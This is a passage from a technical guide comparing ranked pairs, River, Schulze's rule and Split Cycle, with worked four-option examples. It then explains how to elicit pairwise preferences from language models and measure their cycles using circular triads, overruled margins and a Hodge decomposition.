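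Choosing a larger *p* doesn't fully solve this problem. Suppose the list contains X, Y and several exact copies of Q. Ranking X first overrules a margin of 9 for every copy, while ranking Y first and X last overrules a single margin of 11. At *p* = 3, two copies are enough to put Y first, and at *p* = 9, seven are enough. For any fixed *p*, enough copies will change the result. Tideman acknowledges that it may seem inappropriate to let one majority outweigh any number of slightly smaller ones, but replies that this seems necessary for clone independence if a rule uses only the margins.

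The same feature is harder to defend when the options are really different. For example, among 100 options, Y might beat 98 of them by 13 each, X might beat Y by 11, and each of the 98 might beat X by 9. Ranked pairs then puts X first, although X lost 98 of its 99 comparisons, while Kemeny's rule puts X last. Ranked pairs gives the more sensible answer if the 98 are wordings of a single outcome, but it disregards nearly all the evidence about X if they are 98 different outcomes.

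Condorcet's statistical argument also favours Kemeny's rule here. If each answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the answers in the second example are about 7.6 times as probable under YPQX as under XYPQ. But this calculation treats the answers about P and Q as separate evidence, which is doubtful if the two options are near-copies.

Sampling error can also affect the ranking. X's win over Y takes priority over Q's win over X because 16 answers favored X over Y, while 15 favored Q over X. The standard error of the difference between these two margins is about 5.7, nearly three times the difference itself. If two of the answers for X over Y had gone the other way, ranked pairs would have returned YPQX, with X last instead of first. Kemeny's rule can also change its ranking suddenly, but it would need three more answers for X over Y to move X to first place.

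Ranked pairs also fails reinforcement. Suppose the experimenter collects a second batch of 21 answers per pair for X, Y, P and Q. A negative number in the table means the option named second won.

| Pair | First batch | Second batch | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y over Q | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Q over X | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Y over P | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| P over Q | 1 | 13 | 14 |
| X over Y | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| X over P | −7 | 11 | 4 |

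Each batch alone gives the ranking XYPQ, but combining them gives YPQX, which moves X from first to last. Q beats X by 9 in both batches, but a stronger chain leads from X to Q in each, through Y in the first batch and through P in the second. Neither chain is strong in both batches, so neither can override Q's combined margin of 18 over X.

It is easy to include near-copies in a list of outcomes by accident, which is a good reason to use ranked pairs. This reason is weaker when each pair has only a few answers and the top margins are nearly equal. Running both rules on a short list takes little work, and the experimenter can use a disagreement like the one over X to decide which options to examine for overlap.

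### Equal margins

Ties between margins are common in experiments with language models. With 21 answers per pair, a margin can have only 11 sizes, the odd numbers from 1 to 21. Six options have 15 pairs, so at least two of their margins must be equal. With 100 options, all the margins could differ only if each pair had at least 9,899 answers.

The order in which the rule processes wins with equal margins can change the ranking. Suppose one of the answers for C over D in the four-option example had been for D instead. C's win over D and D's win over A would then both have a margin of 7. If the rule processes C's win first, it returns ABCD. If it processes D's win first, it rejects C's win and later A's win over B, and returns BDAC.

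Tideman originally proposed trying every order of the tied results and declaring a tie between all options that come first in at least one resulting ranking. This treats all options alike but has two drawbacks.

Ties can make clones matter again. Tideman had suspected that his rule was independent of clones even with ties, but Zavist and Tideman found a counterexample with nine voters and seven candidates. In it, one candidate can win when two clones are running, but not when one of the clones drops out. They restored complete independence by using one voter's ballot to break ties. In each tied pair, the candidate ranked higher on that ballot is the leading one. The rule sorts the tied pairs by their leading candidates, in the order of the ballot, and then by their other candidates. This keeps clones together in the final ranking, but gives one voter more influence than the others.

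The other drawback is the amount of computation. Ten tied results can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways. Brill and Fischer proved that deciding whether a given option comes first under some order is NP-complete, although finding one ranking that the rule can return is easy. Deciding whether an option is the only possible winner is coNP-complete.

The proof converts SAT, a logic problem, into an election. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every clause in a list, such as "v is true or w is false". Each variable becomes four options in a cycle with margins of 4, 2, 4 and 2. The rule accepts both results with a margin of 4 but only one of the two with a margin of 2, and the tie-breaking order determines which. Accepting one of these represents true, and accepting the other represents false.

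Each clause becomes an option that beats a special option *d* by 2. To come first, *d* needs a chain to every clause option, and such a chain exists only if the clause contains a variable with the right value. So *d* can win exactly when the SAT formula has a solution, and a fast way to identify all the possible winners would also solve SAT quickly. According to *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017), deciding whether an option can win remains NP-complete with only eight voters.

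Fixing the order of ties in advance avoids this difficulty, but favours some options over others. If there are two options and two voters who disagree, a fixed order has to pick one of the options. Brill and Fischer describe this as a trade-off between neutrality and tractability. Breaking ties with a randomly chosen voter's ballot is fast and treats all voters equally and all options equally, but the result depends on chance. *Computing the Schulze Method for Large-Scale Preference Data Sets* (2025) shows that finding the winner is P-complete even with a fixed order, which suggests that dividing the work among many processors would help little.

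Better search methods can find all the tied winners in many practical cases. *Practical Algorithms for Multi-Stage Voting Rules with Parallel Universes Tiebreaking* (Wang, Sikdar and colleagues, 2019) describes a search through the possible orders that skips unpromising branches and uses machine learning to decide where to look first. In experiments on synthetic and real data, this search was faster overall than integer programming.

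Brill and Fischer expect few ties in elections with many voters and few options. Experiments on language models often have many options and few answers per pair, which makes ties more likely. Ties also arise when a model always gives the same answer to some questions, because all unanimous pairs share the largest possible margin. If every result in a cycle is unanimous, the tie-breaking order alone determines where the rule breaks the cycle.

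An experimenter can repeat the procedure with many random orders of the ties and report how often each option comes first. This can show that several options are possible winners, but it can't prove that an option never wins. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) defines a more cautious version of ranked pairs, which keeps a preference only if the rule accepts it under every order of the ties. In the altered four-option example, this version keeps A over C, B over C and B over D, which aren't enough to determine a complete ranking.

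### The River method

*The River Method* (Döring, Brill and Heitzig, 2025) describes a simpler relative of ranked pairs that selects only a winner. River also starts with the largest margin and rejects any result that would close a cycle. It also rejects a result if the losing option already has an accepted defeat. Each option therefore has at most one accepted defeat. With *n* options, there are always *n* − 1 accepted results, which form a tree with the winner at its root.

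In the four-option example, River accepts A over C, C over D and A over B. It rejects B's wins over C and D because C and D have each already lost an accepted result. A wins, but the resulting tree does not determine the order of B and C. River's advantage is that only one path leads from the winner to each other option, which makes it easy to find the reply to any majority that preferred that option to the winner. Döring and her co-authors illustrate this with the 14 baseball teams of the 2004 American League, where ranked pairs keeps nearly every result between teams and River keeps only 13.

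River also prevents a kind of manipulation that can succeed under ranked pairs. Suppose 13 voters compare F, G and H. F beats G by 9, G beats H by 3 and H beats F by 1, so both methods choose F. Someone then adds W, a worse version of F that every voter ranks below F. The ballots are FWGH from four voters, FGHW from two, HFWG from five and GHFW from two. H beats W by 5 and W beats G by 5, so ranked pairs accepts these wins first and rejects G's win over H, which moves H into first place. Clone independence doesn't prevent this, because some voters rank G or H between F and W, so W isn't a clone of F.

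River still chooses F. It first accepts F's win over W, then F's win over G. It rejects W's win over G because it has already accepted a defeat of G, so no chain runs from H to G. Döring and her co-authors prove that adding an option that every voter ranks below some existing option never changes the River winner, if ties are broken suitably.

Ties are also easier to handle under River. In *Cost-Free Neutrality for the River Method*, Döring, Malanowski and Neubert (2025) present a polynomial-time algorithm that finds every option that can win under some order of the ties. They used simulated elections without a Condorcet winner to compare it with programs that try the orders one by one. With seven or more options, those programs repeatedly exceeded a 30-minute limit for both River and ranked pairs. The new algorithm took less than a tenth of a second on the same elections.

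## Schulze's rule and Split Cycle: comparing chains of victories

Ranked pairs overrules a majority only if a chain of victories, each at least as large, leads the other way. Schulze's rule also relies on such chains. For each pair of options, it finds the strongest chain in each direction and compares the two, whereas ranked pairs accepts results one at a time. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze 2018) dates the proposal to 1997 and proves the rule's main properties.

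### The strongest chain

A chain from X to Y is a series of victories in which X beats some option, that option beats another, and so on until one of them beats Y. Its strength is its smallest margin, and a direct win is a chain with one step. Let *P*(X, Y) be the strength of the strongest chain from X to Y, or 0 if there is none. Schulze's rule ranks X above Y if

*P*(X, Y) > *P*(Y, X)

In the four-option example, A beat B by 1. No other option beat B, so every chain to B ends with that win, and *P*(A, B) is 1. B has two chains to A. B > D > A has margins of 3 and 7, so its strength is 3. B > C > D > A has margins of 5, 9 and 7, so its strength is 5. *P*(B, A) is therefore 5, which is greater than *P*(A, B), so B ranks above A.

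| Strongest chain | to A | to B | to C | to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from A | – | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| from B | 5 | – | 5 | 5 |
| from C | 7 | 1 | – | 9 |
| from D | 7 | 1 | 7 | – |

The ranking is BACD. It contradicts D's win over A by 7 and A's win over B by 1. Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs give ABCD, which contradicts only D's win over A.

The extra contradiction makes sense if the aim is to choose a winner, which is what Schulze designed the rule for. B's only loss is by 1 and A's is by 7, so putting B first overrules a smaller majority. Minimax is based on the same reasoning, and Schulze cites simulations in which the two rules agreed almost 99 per cent of the time. The reasoning is weaker for a full ranking, because every ranking must overrule at least one win by 7 or more, and one that overrules D's win over A doesn't also need to overrule A's win over B.

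### Why the result is transitive

The proof uses the fact that a chain from X to Y followed by a chain from Y to Z forms a chain from X to Z that is as strong as the weaker of the two. If the joined chain visits an option twice, one can cut out the loop without lowering the smallest margin. So *P*(X, Z) is at least the smaller of *P*(X, Y) and *P*(Y, Z).

Now suppose that X ranks above Y and Y above Z. There are two cases.

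If *P*(X, Y) is at least as large as *P*(Y, Z), joining the chains at Y shows that *P*(X, Z) ≥ *P*(Y, Z). A chain from Z to X, followed by the strongest chain from X to Y, also leads from Z to Y. The second part is stronger than *P*(Z, Y), so the first part cannot be, and *P*(Z, X) ≤ *P*(Z, Y). Together these give

*P*(Z, X) ≤ *P*(Z, Y) < *P*(Y, Z) ≤ *P*(X, Z)

If *P*(X, Y) is smaller than *P*(Y, Z), joining the chains at Y shows that *P*(X, Z) ≥ *P*(X, Y). The strongest chain from Y to Z, followed by a chain from Z to X, leads from Y to X. Here the first part is stronger than *P*(Y, X), so the second part cannot be. This gives

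*P*(Z, X) ≤ *P*(Y, X) < *P*(X, Y) ≤ *P*(X, Z)

In both cases X ranks above Z.

### Computing and checking the chains

A short program finds all the strongest chains:

1. Set *P*(X, Y) to X's margin over Y if X won, and to 0 otherwise.
2. Take each option Z in turn. For every pair X and Y, work out the smaller of *P*(X, Z) and *P*(Z, Y). If it is larger than the current *P*(X, Y), replace *P*(X, Y) with it.

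After each round of step 2, the table holds the strongest chains that pass only through the options processed so far. In the example, the round for C raises the strength of B's chain to D from 3 to 5, and the round for D then finds the chain of strength 5 from B to A. Step 2 makes *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) checks, which is 24 for four options and about 970,000 for 100. Schulze warns that Z must be in the outermost loop, since otherwise a single run can miss some of the strongest chains.

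Anyone can check an individual result without rerunning the program. To prove that B ranks above A, an experimenter presents the chain B > C > D > A, which has strength 5, then divides the options into {A, C, D} and {B} and points out that nothing in the first group beat B by 5 or more. Every chain from A to B has to cross from the first group to the second, so none can have a strength of 5 or more.

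As with ranked pairs, the choice between margins and ratios of votes matters only when some pairs have more answers than others. If the experimenter asks about D and A twice as often and gets the same proportions, Schulze's rule returns BDAC with margins but still returns BACD with ratios.

### Clones, monotonicity and reversal

Like ranked pairs, Schulze's rule is independent of clones, since a clone only duplicates existing chains. Schulze illustrates how similar options can split votes with a 1969 vote to name a Canadian city. "Thunder Bay" won with 15,870 votes because "Lakehead" and "The Lakehead" split 23,679 votes, although a majority in opinion polls had preferred "The Lakehead" to "Thunder Bay".

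The basic rule is less reliable at ordering the clones themselves. Suppose the four-option example lists A in two wordings, and the first wording beats the second by 5. Each wording also has a chain of strength 7 to the other through C and D, so the basic rule ties them despite the direct result. Schulze's extended version breaks such ties by first ranking the clones on their own.

The rule is monotonic for every place in the ranking, whereas ranked pairs guarantees this only for first place. Moving X up on a ballot can widen X's wins and narrow its losses, but it leaves the margins between other options unchanged. Chains from X therefore never get weaker and chains to X never get stronger, so X stays above every option it was already above.

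Reversing every ballot reverses the ranking, because each chain from X to Y becomes an equally strong chain from Y to X. Minimax lacks this property. In the earlier example with 27 voters, it puts D first although D loses to all three clones. If every ballot is reversed, D beats all three, and minimax still puts it first.

### Dependence on the last-placed option

Schulze's rule fails local independence. In the four-option example, suppose the experimenter removes D, which came last in BACD. A beats B by 1 and C by 11, and B beats C by 5, so no cycle remains and the ranking becomes ABC. A and B change places because B's strongest chain to A went through D. Ranked pairs, which satisfies local independence, keeps A ahead of B with or without D.

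Munger objected that removing the first option could move the second to last place. Schulze proves that this cannot happen, and that removing the first or last option never completely reverses the order of the rest. This guarantee is much weaker than local independence, as the swap of A and B shows.

Like ranked pairs, Schulze's rule never adds up margins, so one large margin can outweigh many slightly smaller ones. In the second example of the previous section, Schulze's rule returns XYQP, while Kemeny's rule puts X last. Schulze's rule puts X first because X beat Y by 11 and the strongest chain of victories from Y back to X has strength 9.

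Many organisations have accepted these trade-offs when choosing a winner. The software project Debian adopted the rule in 2003 by 144 votes to 16, the Wikimedia Foundation used it for three board elections, and the Spanish town of Silla adopted it for referendums. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, in which language models draft statements that a group can agree on, also uses it. By Schulze's own count, more than 200 organisations with over four million members used the rule in October 2026.

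### Ties without equal margins

Two options can tie under Schulze's rule even if all the margins are different. Suppose R beats U by 11, S beats U by 9, T beats R by 7, T beats S by 5, U beats T by 3, and R beats S by 1. The strongest chain from R to S is R > U > T > S, and the strongest from S to R is S > U > T > R. The weakest step in both is U's win over T, so both have strength 3. T comes first, R and S tie, and U comes last. To break the tie, Schulze excludes the shared weakest step and compares the strongest remaining chains. R's direct win over S then puts R ahead of S, and the ranking is TRSU.

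Equal margins can also leave an option with no definite place in the ranking. Suppose A had beaten B by 13 to 8 in the four-option example, a margin of 5. The strongest chains between B and each other option would then have strength 5 in both directions. B would tie with A, C and D, while A would still rank above C and C above D, so BACD, ABCD, ACBD and ACDB would all be possible rankings. One more answer for A over B would put B last, making the ranking ACDB.

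Schulze considers this behaviour an advantage, because B passes through every place on its way down. Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs can jump between two distant rankings and skip those in between. Still, only three changed answers move B from first to last under Schulze's rule. The rule also does not respond to a change in the closest result in the actual data, which is between A and B. If one answer about that pair had gone the other way, Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs would have changed their first place, but Schulze's rule would still have returned BACD.

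### Split Cycle

Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Split Cycle*, object to letting an option lose its place to one it beat. In the four-option example, A's supporters would have to accept that B ranks higher because of results involving C and D, even though A beat B. Their own method, Split Cycle, lets X defeat Y only if X won their direct comparison. It has two steps:

1. In every cycle, mark the victory with the smallest margin, or all such victories if several are equal.
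2. Discard the marked victories. The rest count as defeats.

| Cycle | Margins | Victory to discard |
|---|---|---|
| A > C > D > A | 11, 9, 7 | D over A |
| A > B > D > A | 1, 3, 7 | A over B |
| A > B > C > D > A | 1, 5, 9, 7 | A over B |

Four defeats remain: A over C, C over D, B over C and B over D. Ranked pairs also rejects D's win over A, but it then accepts A's win over B because that win no longer completes a cycle. Split Cycle examines each cycle separately, even if discarding another victory has already broken it. The order of the steps therefore doesn't matter, and the method needs no rule for processing equal margins.

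The defeats never form a cycle, because any such cycle would also be a cycle of victories, and step 2 would have discarded its weakest victory. At least one option is therefore undefeated. If every option were defeated, one could keep moving from each option to one that defeated it until an option came up twice, which would complete a cycle of defeats.

An acyclic relation need not be transitive. Here A defeats C and C defeats D, but A does not defeat D, because D won their direct comparison. Holliday and Pacuit compare this to a sports tournament, where one team can beat a second, and the second a third, without the first beating the third. Choosing a winner requires only that at least one candidate be undefeated, and both A and B are.

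Split Cycle can also be defined using chains. X defeats Y if X's margin over Y is greater than *P*(Y, X), the strength of the strongest chain from Y to X, so the program for Schulze's rule can also compute Split Cycle. Since *P*(X, Y) is never smaller than X's direct margin, every Split Cycle defeat agrees with Schulze's ranking. Ranked pairs also agrees with every defeat, because it rejects a victory only if that victory would be the weakest in some cycle.

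### The case for stopping short of a ranking

Split Cycle satisfies a weakened form of Arrow's independence condition. If every voter has the same preference between X and Y in two elections, a defeat between X and Y in one election may disappear in the other but may not reverse. Schulze's rule violates this condition. It ranks B above A, but if A had beaten D by 7 instead of losing by 7, A would have beaten every other option and ranked above B, even though every voter's preference between A and B is the same in both cases. Under Split Cycle, neither A nor B defeats the other in the actual election, and A would defeat B if it had beaten D.

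Holliday and Pacuit cite a theorem by Baigent about rules that always return a transitive ranking, possibly with ties. Even when this weaker condition replaces full independence, a rule that satisfies it and Arrow's other conditions must give some voter a veto, meaning that the result never ranks Y above X when that voter prefers X to Y. Split Cycle avoids the veto because its defeats are acyclic but not always transitive.

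A voting rule may have to drop one candidate's defeat of another even when no voter has changed their ranking of the two. Suppose three voters submit ABC, BCA and ACB. A beats both B and C by two votes to one, so A should defeat B. If the third voter swaps A and C, the ballots become Condorcet's example of ABC, BCA and CAB. A still beats B by two to one, but the three candidates are now in identical positions. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle* (2022) argues from such pairs of elections that no rule can keep A's defeat of B if it treats voters alike, treats candidates alike and always leaves someone undefeated.

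Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, build a condition on this idea. A defeat must survive if other options leave or if the margins on other pairs shrink, since such changes can only remove or weaken cycles. They add five milder conditions:

- The rule treats voters alike and options alike.
- Some option is always undefeated.
- Copying every ballot preserves all defeats.
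- With two options, extra support for the winner never undoes its win.
- Adding two exactly opposite ballots changes nothing.

They prove that Split Cycle is the most decisive rule that meets all six conditions, meaning that if any such rule has X defeat Y, so does Split Cycle. So any rule that puts A above B or B above A in the four-option example breaks at least one of the conditions.

The example also shows what can go wrong when a rule is more decisive. Without C, ranked pairs returns BDA, so B wins. When C joins, ranked pairs puts A first, even though B beats C by 5. Under Split Cycle, an option that would win without a newcomer and that beats the newcomer always remains among the winners. Schulze's rule, like ranked pairs, can violate this guarantee. Holliday and Pacuit simulated elections with seven candidates and found that Schulze's rule violated it in over half of the elections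 where it named fewer winners than Split Cycle.

However, Döring and colleagues note that Split Cycle often leaves several winners, whereas ranked pairs, Schulze's rule and River usually choose one. The requirement that defeats be direct is meant to be fair to a candidate's supporters, so it has less force if a language model's answers are noisy evidence of a true order. If the answers come from conflicting perspectives, leaving the order of A and B undecided may describe the model better than choosing either order.

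### From defeats to a full ranking

An experimenter who needs a full ranking has to add two things to Split Cycle. The first is transitivity, which puts A above D because A defeats C and C defeats D. This can't create a cycle, because the defeats contain none, but it overrules D's win over A on the basis of indirect results, which Holliday and Pacuit wanted to avoid.

The second is a way to order the pairs that remain undecided. In the example, only ABCD and BACD agree with all four defeats, so only the order of A and B is undecided. Ranked pairs puts A first because A won the direct comparison, and Schulze's rule puts B first because B's chain is stronger. Restoring the direct result for every undecided pair doesn't always work. If three options form a cycle with equal margins, Split Cycle discards all three victories, and restoring them brings back the cycle.

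### Tiers

A more cautious approach is to tie any two options that share a cycle, meaning that a chain of victories leads from each to the other. Graph theorists call the resulting tiers the strongly connected components of the tournament.

When no pair is tied, every member of a higher tier beats every member of a lower one. Suppose instead that X and Y are in different tiers and X beats Y, but some member of Y's tier beats some member of X's. A chain of victories would then lead from X to Y, through Y's tier, back to X's tier and on to X. X and Y would share a cycle and so belong to the same tier, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out a cycle among the tiers, so the result is a transitive ranking with ties that never contradicts a majority.

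Counting wins is enough to find the tiers. Sort the options by the number of opponents they beat. The first *k* options are separate from the rest if they beat every option below them, which happens exactly when their wins add up to *k*(*k* − 1)/2 + *k*(*n* − *k*). In the four-option example, the options have 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins. The first one, two and three options would need 3, 5 and 6 wins to be separate, but they have 2, 4 and 5. All four options therefore share one tier and tie, even though A beat C by 16 to 5.

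Voting theorists call the top tier the Smith set. Schulze's rule always ranks higher tiers above lower ones, and Schulze proves that removing an option from one tier doesn't change the order within any other tier. So the rule can violate local independence only among options that share a tier, as A, B and D do.

Schulze's ranking also emerges from tiers if one gradually ignores larger and larger margins.

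| Smallest margin counted | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C and D tie |
| 3 | B, then A, C and D tied |
| 9 | A, then C, then D, with no results left for B |

The second row puts B first and the third orders the others, which gives BACD. In general, X ranks above Y under Schulze's rule exactly when, at some threshold, a chain leads from X to Y but none leads back. An experimenter who distrusts small margins can choose a threshold in advance and publish the resulting tiers. With a threshold of 3, B would be first and A, C and D would be tied, which leaves the cycle among those three visible.

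## Eliciting pairwise preferences from a language model and measuring their cycles

In an election, the ballots determine the table of margins. When the voter is a language model, the table also depends on which answers the prompt permits, which option it lists first, how it words the question and how many times the experimenter repeats it. Each of these factors can create or hide a cycle.

### Getting an answer for every pair

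Most experimenters use forced choice, which permits only two answers. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) showed models two sentences describing wrongful acts, labelled 1 and 2, and asked for only the number of the worse one. Models can still give other answers. When *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) asked models to choose between gambles, one model chose the first, then the second, then neither. The study therefore ended each prompt with "I choose Gamble" and accepted only one more token, the unit of text a model produces at each step.

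*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) defines a completeness index as the probability that a model answers with one of the options offered. This probability averaged at least 98 per cent in the five models Wasson and colleagues tested, so they discarded all other answers and rescaled the probabilities of the offered options to add up to 1.

Discarding answers matters more when a model often refuses. Suppose that in the four-option example the model declines 12 of the 21 questions about D and A, and D wins the other nine by 6 to 3. D's share is still two thirds, but its margin falls from 7 to 3, and Borda's rule returns ABCD instead of BADC. Dividing each margin by the number of valid answers for that pair avoids this. If the model refuses every question about D and A, no correction is possible, and the preferences look transitive because every cycle includes the missing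 pair. Experimenters should therefore report refusals for each pair.

### Which option comes first

Language models often favour an option because of its position in the prompt. Suppose a model always picks the option listed first. If the experimenter asks about A and B, then B and C, then C and A, the answers form a cycle. If the last question lists A before C instead, the same model appears to have the ranking ABC. Both results depend only on the listing order, so neither is evidence of a preference among the options.

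In *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) asked five models to compare pairs of possible answers to exam questions, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4o preferred the same answer in both orders for only 67 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for random choices. But within a single order, GPT-4o scored 89 out of 100 for transitivity and the other four models scored at least 94, compared with 59 for random answers. A model that always picked the first option would score 100, so position bias can produce high transitivity within one order.

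Asking about each pair in both orders and adding up the answers cancels a fixed preference for one position, but only if each order has the same number of answers. The 21 answers in the four-option example can't be split evenly. With 11 in one order and 10 in the other, a model that always picked the first option would produce a margin of 1, the same as A's margin over B. An even number of answers, split equally between the orders, prevents this, although pairs can then tie.

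With one answer in each order, the average is +1 or −1 if the same option wins both times and 0 otherwise. If each answer is wrong with probability *ε*, Li calculates that the average is 0 with probability 2*ε*(1 − *ε*) and favours the wrong option with probability *ε*². At an error rate of 10 per cent, 18 per cent of pairs tie and 1 per cent favour the wrong option. More answers give finer margins and make it possible to estimate a separate error rate for each position, although Li found the two rates similar in six families of models.

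Recording every disagreement between the two orders as a tie creates a different problem, because A can tie with B, and B with C, while A beats C in both orders. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) counted this as a violation of transitivity in *TrustJudge*, and found that ties caused most of the violations among language models that judged answers. When they instead summed the probability of each outcome (win, loss or tie) across both orders and recorded the most probable one, the violation rate for Llama-3.1-70B fell from 15 to 4 per cent. Rates from different studies are hard to compare because not all of them count violations that involve ties. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), for example, reports rates of 5 to 15 per cent for three judges but counts only strict cycles.

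### Several wordings and repeated answers

Asking in several wordings shows whether a preference depends on the phrasing. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to compare films in four wordings, with 4,000 comparisons per wording for each model, and fitted a separate Bradley-Terry ranking to the results from each wording. Pooling the wordings before looking for cycles would have hidden any differences between them.

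Pooling can also create a cycle. Wasson and colleagues give a numerical example that could describe one model's answers to two wordings. Each number is the probability of choosing the first option in a pair.

| | X over Y | Y over Z | X over Z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | XYZ |
| Wording 2 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.00 | YZX |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.45 | X > Y > Z > X |

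Each wording gives a transitive ranking, but averaging the two gives a cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox with wordings in place of voters. Instructions that assign the model a role can have the same effect. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that role, since a forecaster and an investor need not give the same answers.

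Repeating the same prompt estimates the model's tendency on that prompt more precisely, but doesn't show how the model would respond to other wordings. Even for the same prompt, repetition often adds little. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, asked models which of two European political parties was more right-wing. GPT-6 Luna's probabilities were below 1 per cent or above 99 per cent in 74 per cent of comparisons, so 21 repeated answers would usually be unanimous, which leaves many margins tied. Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities were that extreme in only 16 per cent of comparisons.

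Reading the probabilities directly takes less compute than sampling, but it is not always possible. Denney and DiGiuseppe report that OpenAI supplies no probabilities when GPT-6 Luna reasons before answering, and that Anthropic never supplies them. Sampling is the only option in these cases, which matters because reasoning can change the result. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparks of Rationality* that models comply better with a set of rationality conditions, including transitivity, when they reason first.

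### Counting circular triads

Once the table is complete, the simplest measure of its cycles is the number of circular triads, which are sets of three options that form a cycle. There is no need to check every set. In a triad without a cycle, exactly one option beats the other two. An option that beats *s* others therefore accounts for *s*(*s* − 1)/2 triads without a cycle, one for each pair of options it beats. Subtracting these from the total leaves the circular triads:

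*T* = *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 − sum of *s*(X)(*s*(X) − 1)/2 over all options X

The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith turned this count into a coefficient of consistency in 1940:

*ζ* = 1 − *T*/*T*max

*T*max is the largest possible number of circular triads. If *n* is the number of options, *T*max is (*n*³ − *n*)/24 when *n* is odd and (*n*³ − 4*n*)/24 when *n* is even. The coefficient is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many circular triads as possible.

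In the four-option example, A and B each beat two options, and C and D each beat one. Of the four triads, 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2 contain no cycle. The other two are cyclic, so *T* is 2. This is the maximum for four options, so *ζ* is 0.

This result is weak evidence because there are only four options. The coefficient can only be 0, ½ or 1, and deciding each preference by coin flip would give 0 in 24 of the 64 equally likely patterns and 1 in another 24. The coefficient is more informative for longer lists. Coin flips make a quarter of all triads circular on average, so the average coefficient is ½ for four options but only 0.09 for 30.

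### Margins that any ranking must overrule

Like Copeland's rule, the coefficient ignores the size of the margins. Dividing the lowest Kemeny cost by the sum of all the margins takes size into account, and gives the share of the total margin that the best ranking contradicts. In the example, this share is 7 out of 36, or 19 per cent. By this measure the data look fairly consistent, since reversing one result removes every cycle.

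With four options, the best ranking overrules at most a third of the total margin, so this measure can't exceed 12 of 36 here. It is also slow to compute exactly for long lists, because it requires finding Kemeny's ranking.

### Splitting the margins into scores and cycles

A third measure asks how much of the table scores can explain. Jiang, Lim and colleagues proposed it in 2011, using a branch of mathematics called Hodge theory. Give each option X a score *q*(X), and choose the scores to minimise

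sum over all pairs of (*m*(X, Y) − (*q*(X) − *q*(Y)))²

When every pair has the same number of answers, each option's least-squares score is its Borda score divided by the number of options. In the example, the scores are 1.25 for A, 1.75 for B, −1.75 for C and −1.25 for D. For each pair, the difference between the two scores is the transitive part of the margin, and the rest is the cyclic part.

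| Result | Margin | Explained by scores | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 11 | 3 | 8 |
| C over D | 9 | −0.5 | 9.5 |
| D over A | 7 | −2.5 | 9.5 |
| B over C | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| B over D | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A over B | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Sum of squares | 286 | 37 | 249 |

In the cyclic part, each option's wins and losses cancel. For example, A beats C by 8 and B by 1.5 but loses to D by 9.5. The column is the sum of two loops, one of strength 8 around A > C > D > A and one of strength 1.5 around A > B > C > D > A.

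The two parts are orthogonal, so their squares add up to the squares of the margins. Scores explain 37 of the 286 units, about 13 per cent, and the cyclic part makes up the other 249. If the 21 answers per pair were coin flips, each part would average 63 units. The part that scores explain is therefore no larger than chance would produce, but chance would produce a cyclic part of at least 249 units less than 1 per cent of the time. The Bradley-Terry fit gave similar evidence.

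If some pairs have no answers, the decomposition has a third part, the harmonic part, which captures cycles around the gaps. Suppose the experimenter compares only A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A. The answers can still form the cycle A > B > C > D > A, but a count of circular triads misses it because no three options have all their pairs compared. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) avoids a harmonic part in its estimates by modelling a preference for every pair, observed or not. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) uses a similar split into scores and cycles to model human preferences when training language models.

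### Why the measures disagree

The four-option data are as cyclic as possible by the coefficient of consistency and mostly cyclic by the Hodge decomposition, but mostly consistent by the share of overruled margin. Two small variations help explain why these results differ.

| Data | *ζ* | Margin overruled | Squares explained by scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0 | 19% | 13% |
| One answer changes from A to B | 0.5 | 19% | 14% |
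| Four wins transferred around the A-C-D cycle | 1 | 0% | 80% |

In the second row, B beats A by 11 to 10 instead of losing by the same score. This removes one of the two circular triads, so the coefficient *ζ* rises sharply, while the measures that use margins barely change. An experimenter who reports *ζ* should check how many of the pairwise results are this close.

The third row is the altered table from the discussion of Borda's rule. It contains no cycle, but the Hodge decomposition still assigns 20 per cent of the sum of squared margins to the cyclic part. Scores can explain a table completely only if margins add up along a chain, so that A's margin over C equals A's margin over B plus B's over C. The margins of a single ballot ABC don't add up this way, because all three are 1. Scores explain only 89 per cent of that ballot's sum of squares, and the figure falls towards two thirds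 for a single ballot that ranks many options. A large cyclic part therefore means that scores summarise the margins badly, which can happen without a cycle of majorities.

All three measures also mix stable tendencies with noise. If a model picks the better of two options 60 per cent of the time, one answer per pair among three options produces a cycle 24 per cent of the time. Taking the majority of 101 answers per pair reduces this to about 2 per cent. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* therefore compares the share of circular triads with simulations on the same pairs, some using coin flips and others a fitted Bradley-Terry model.

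### Consistency within a run and stability between runs

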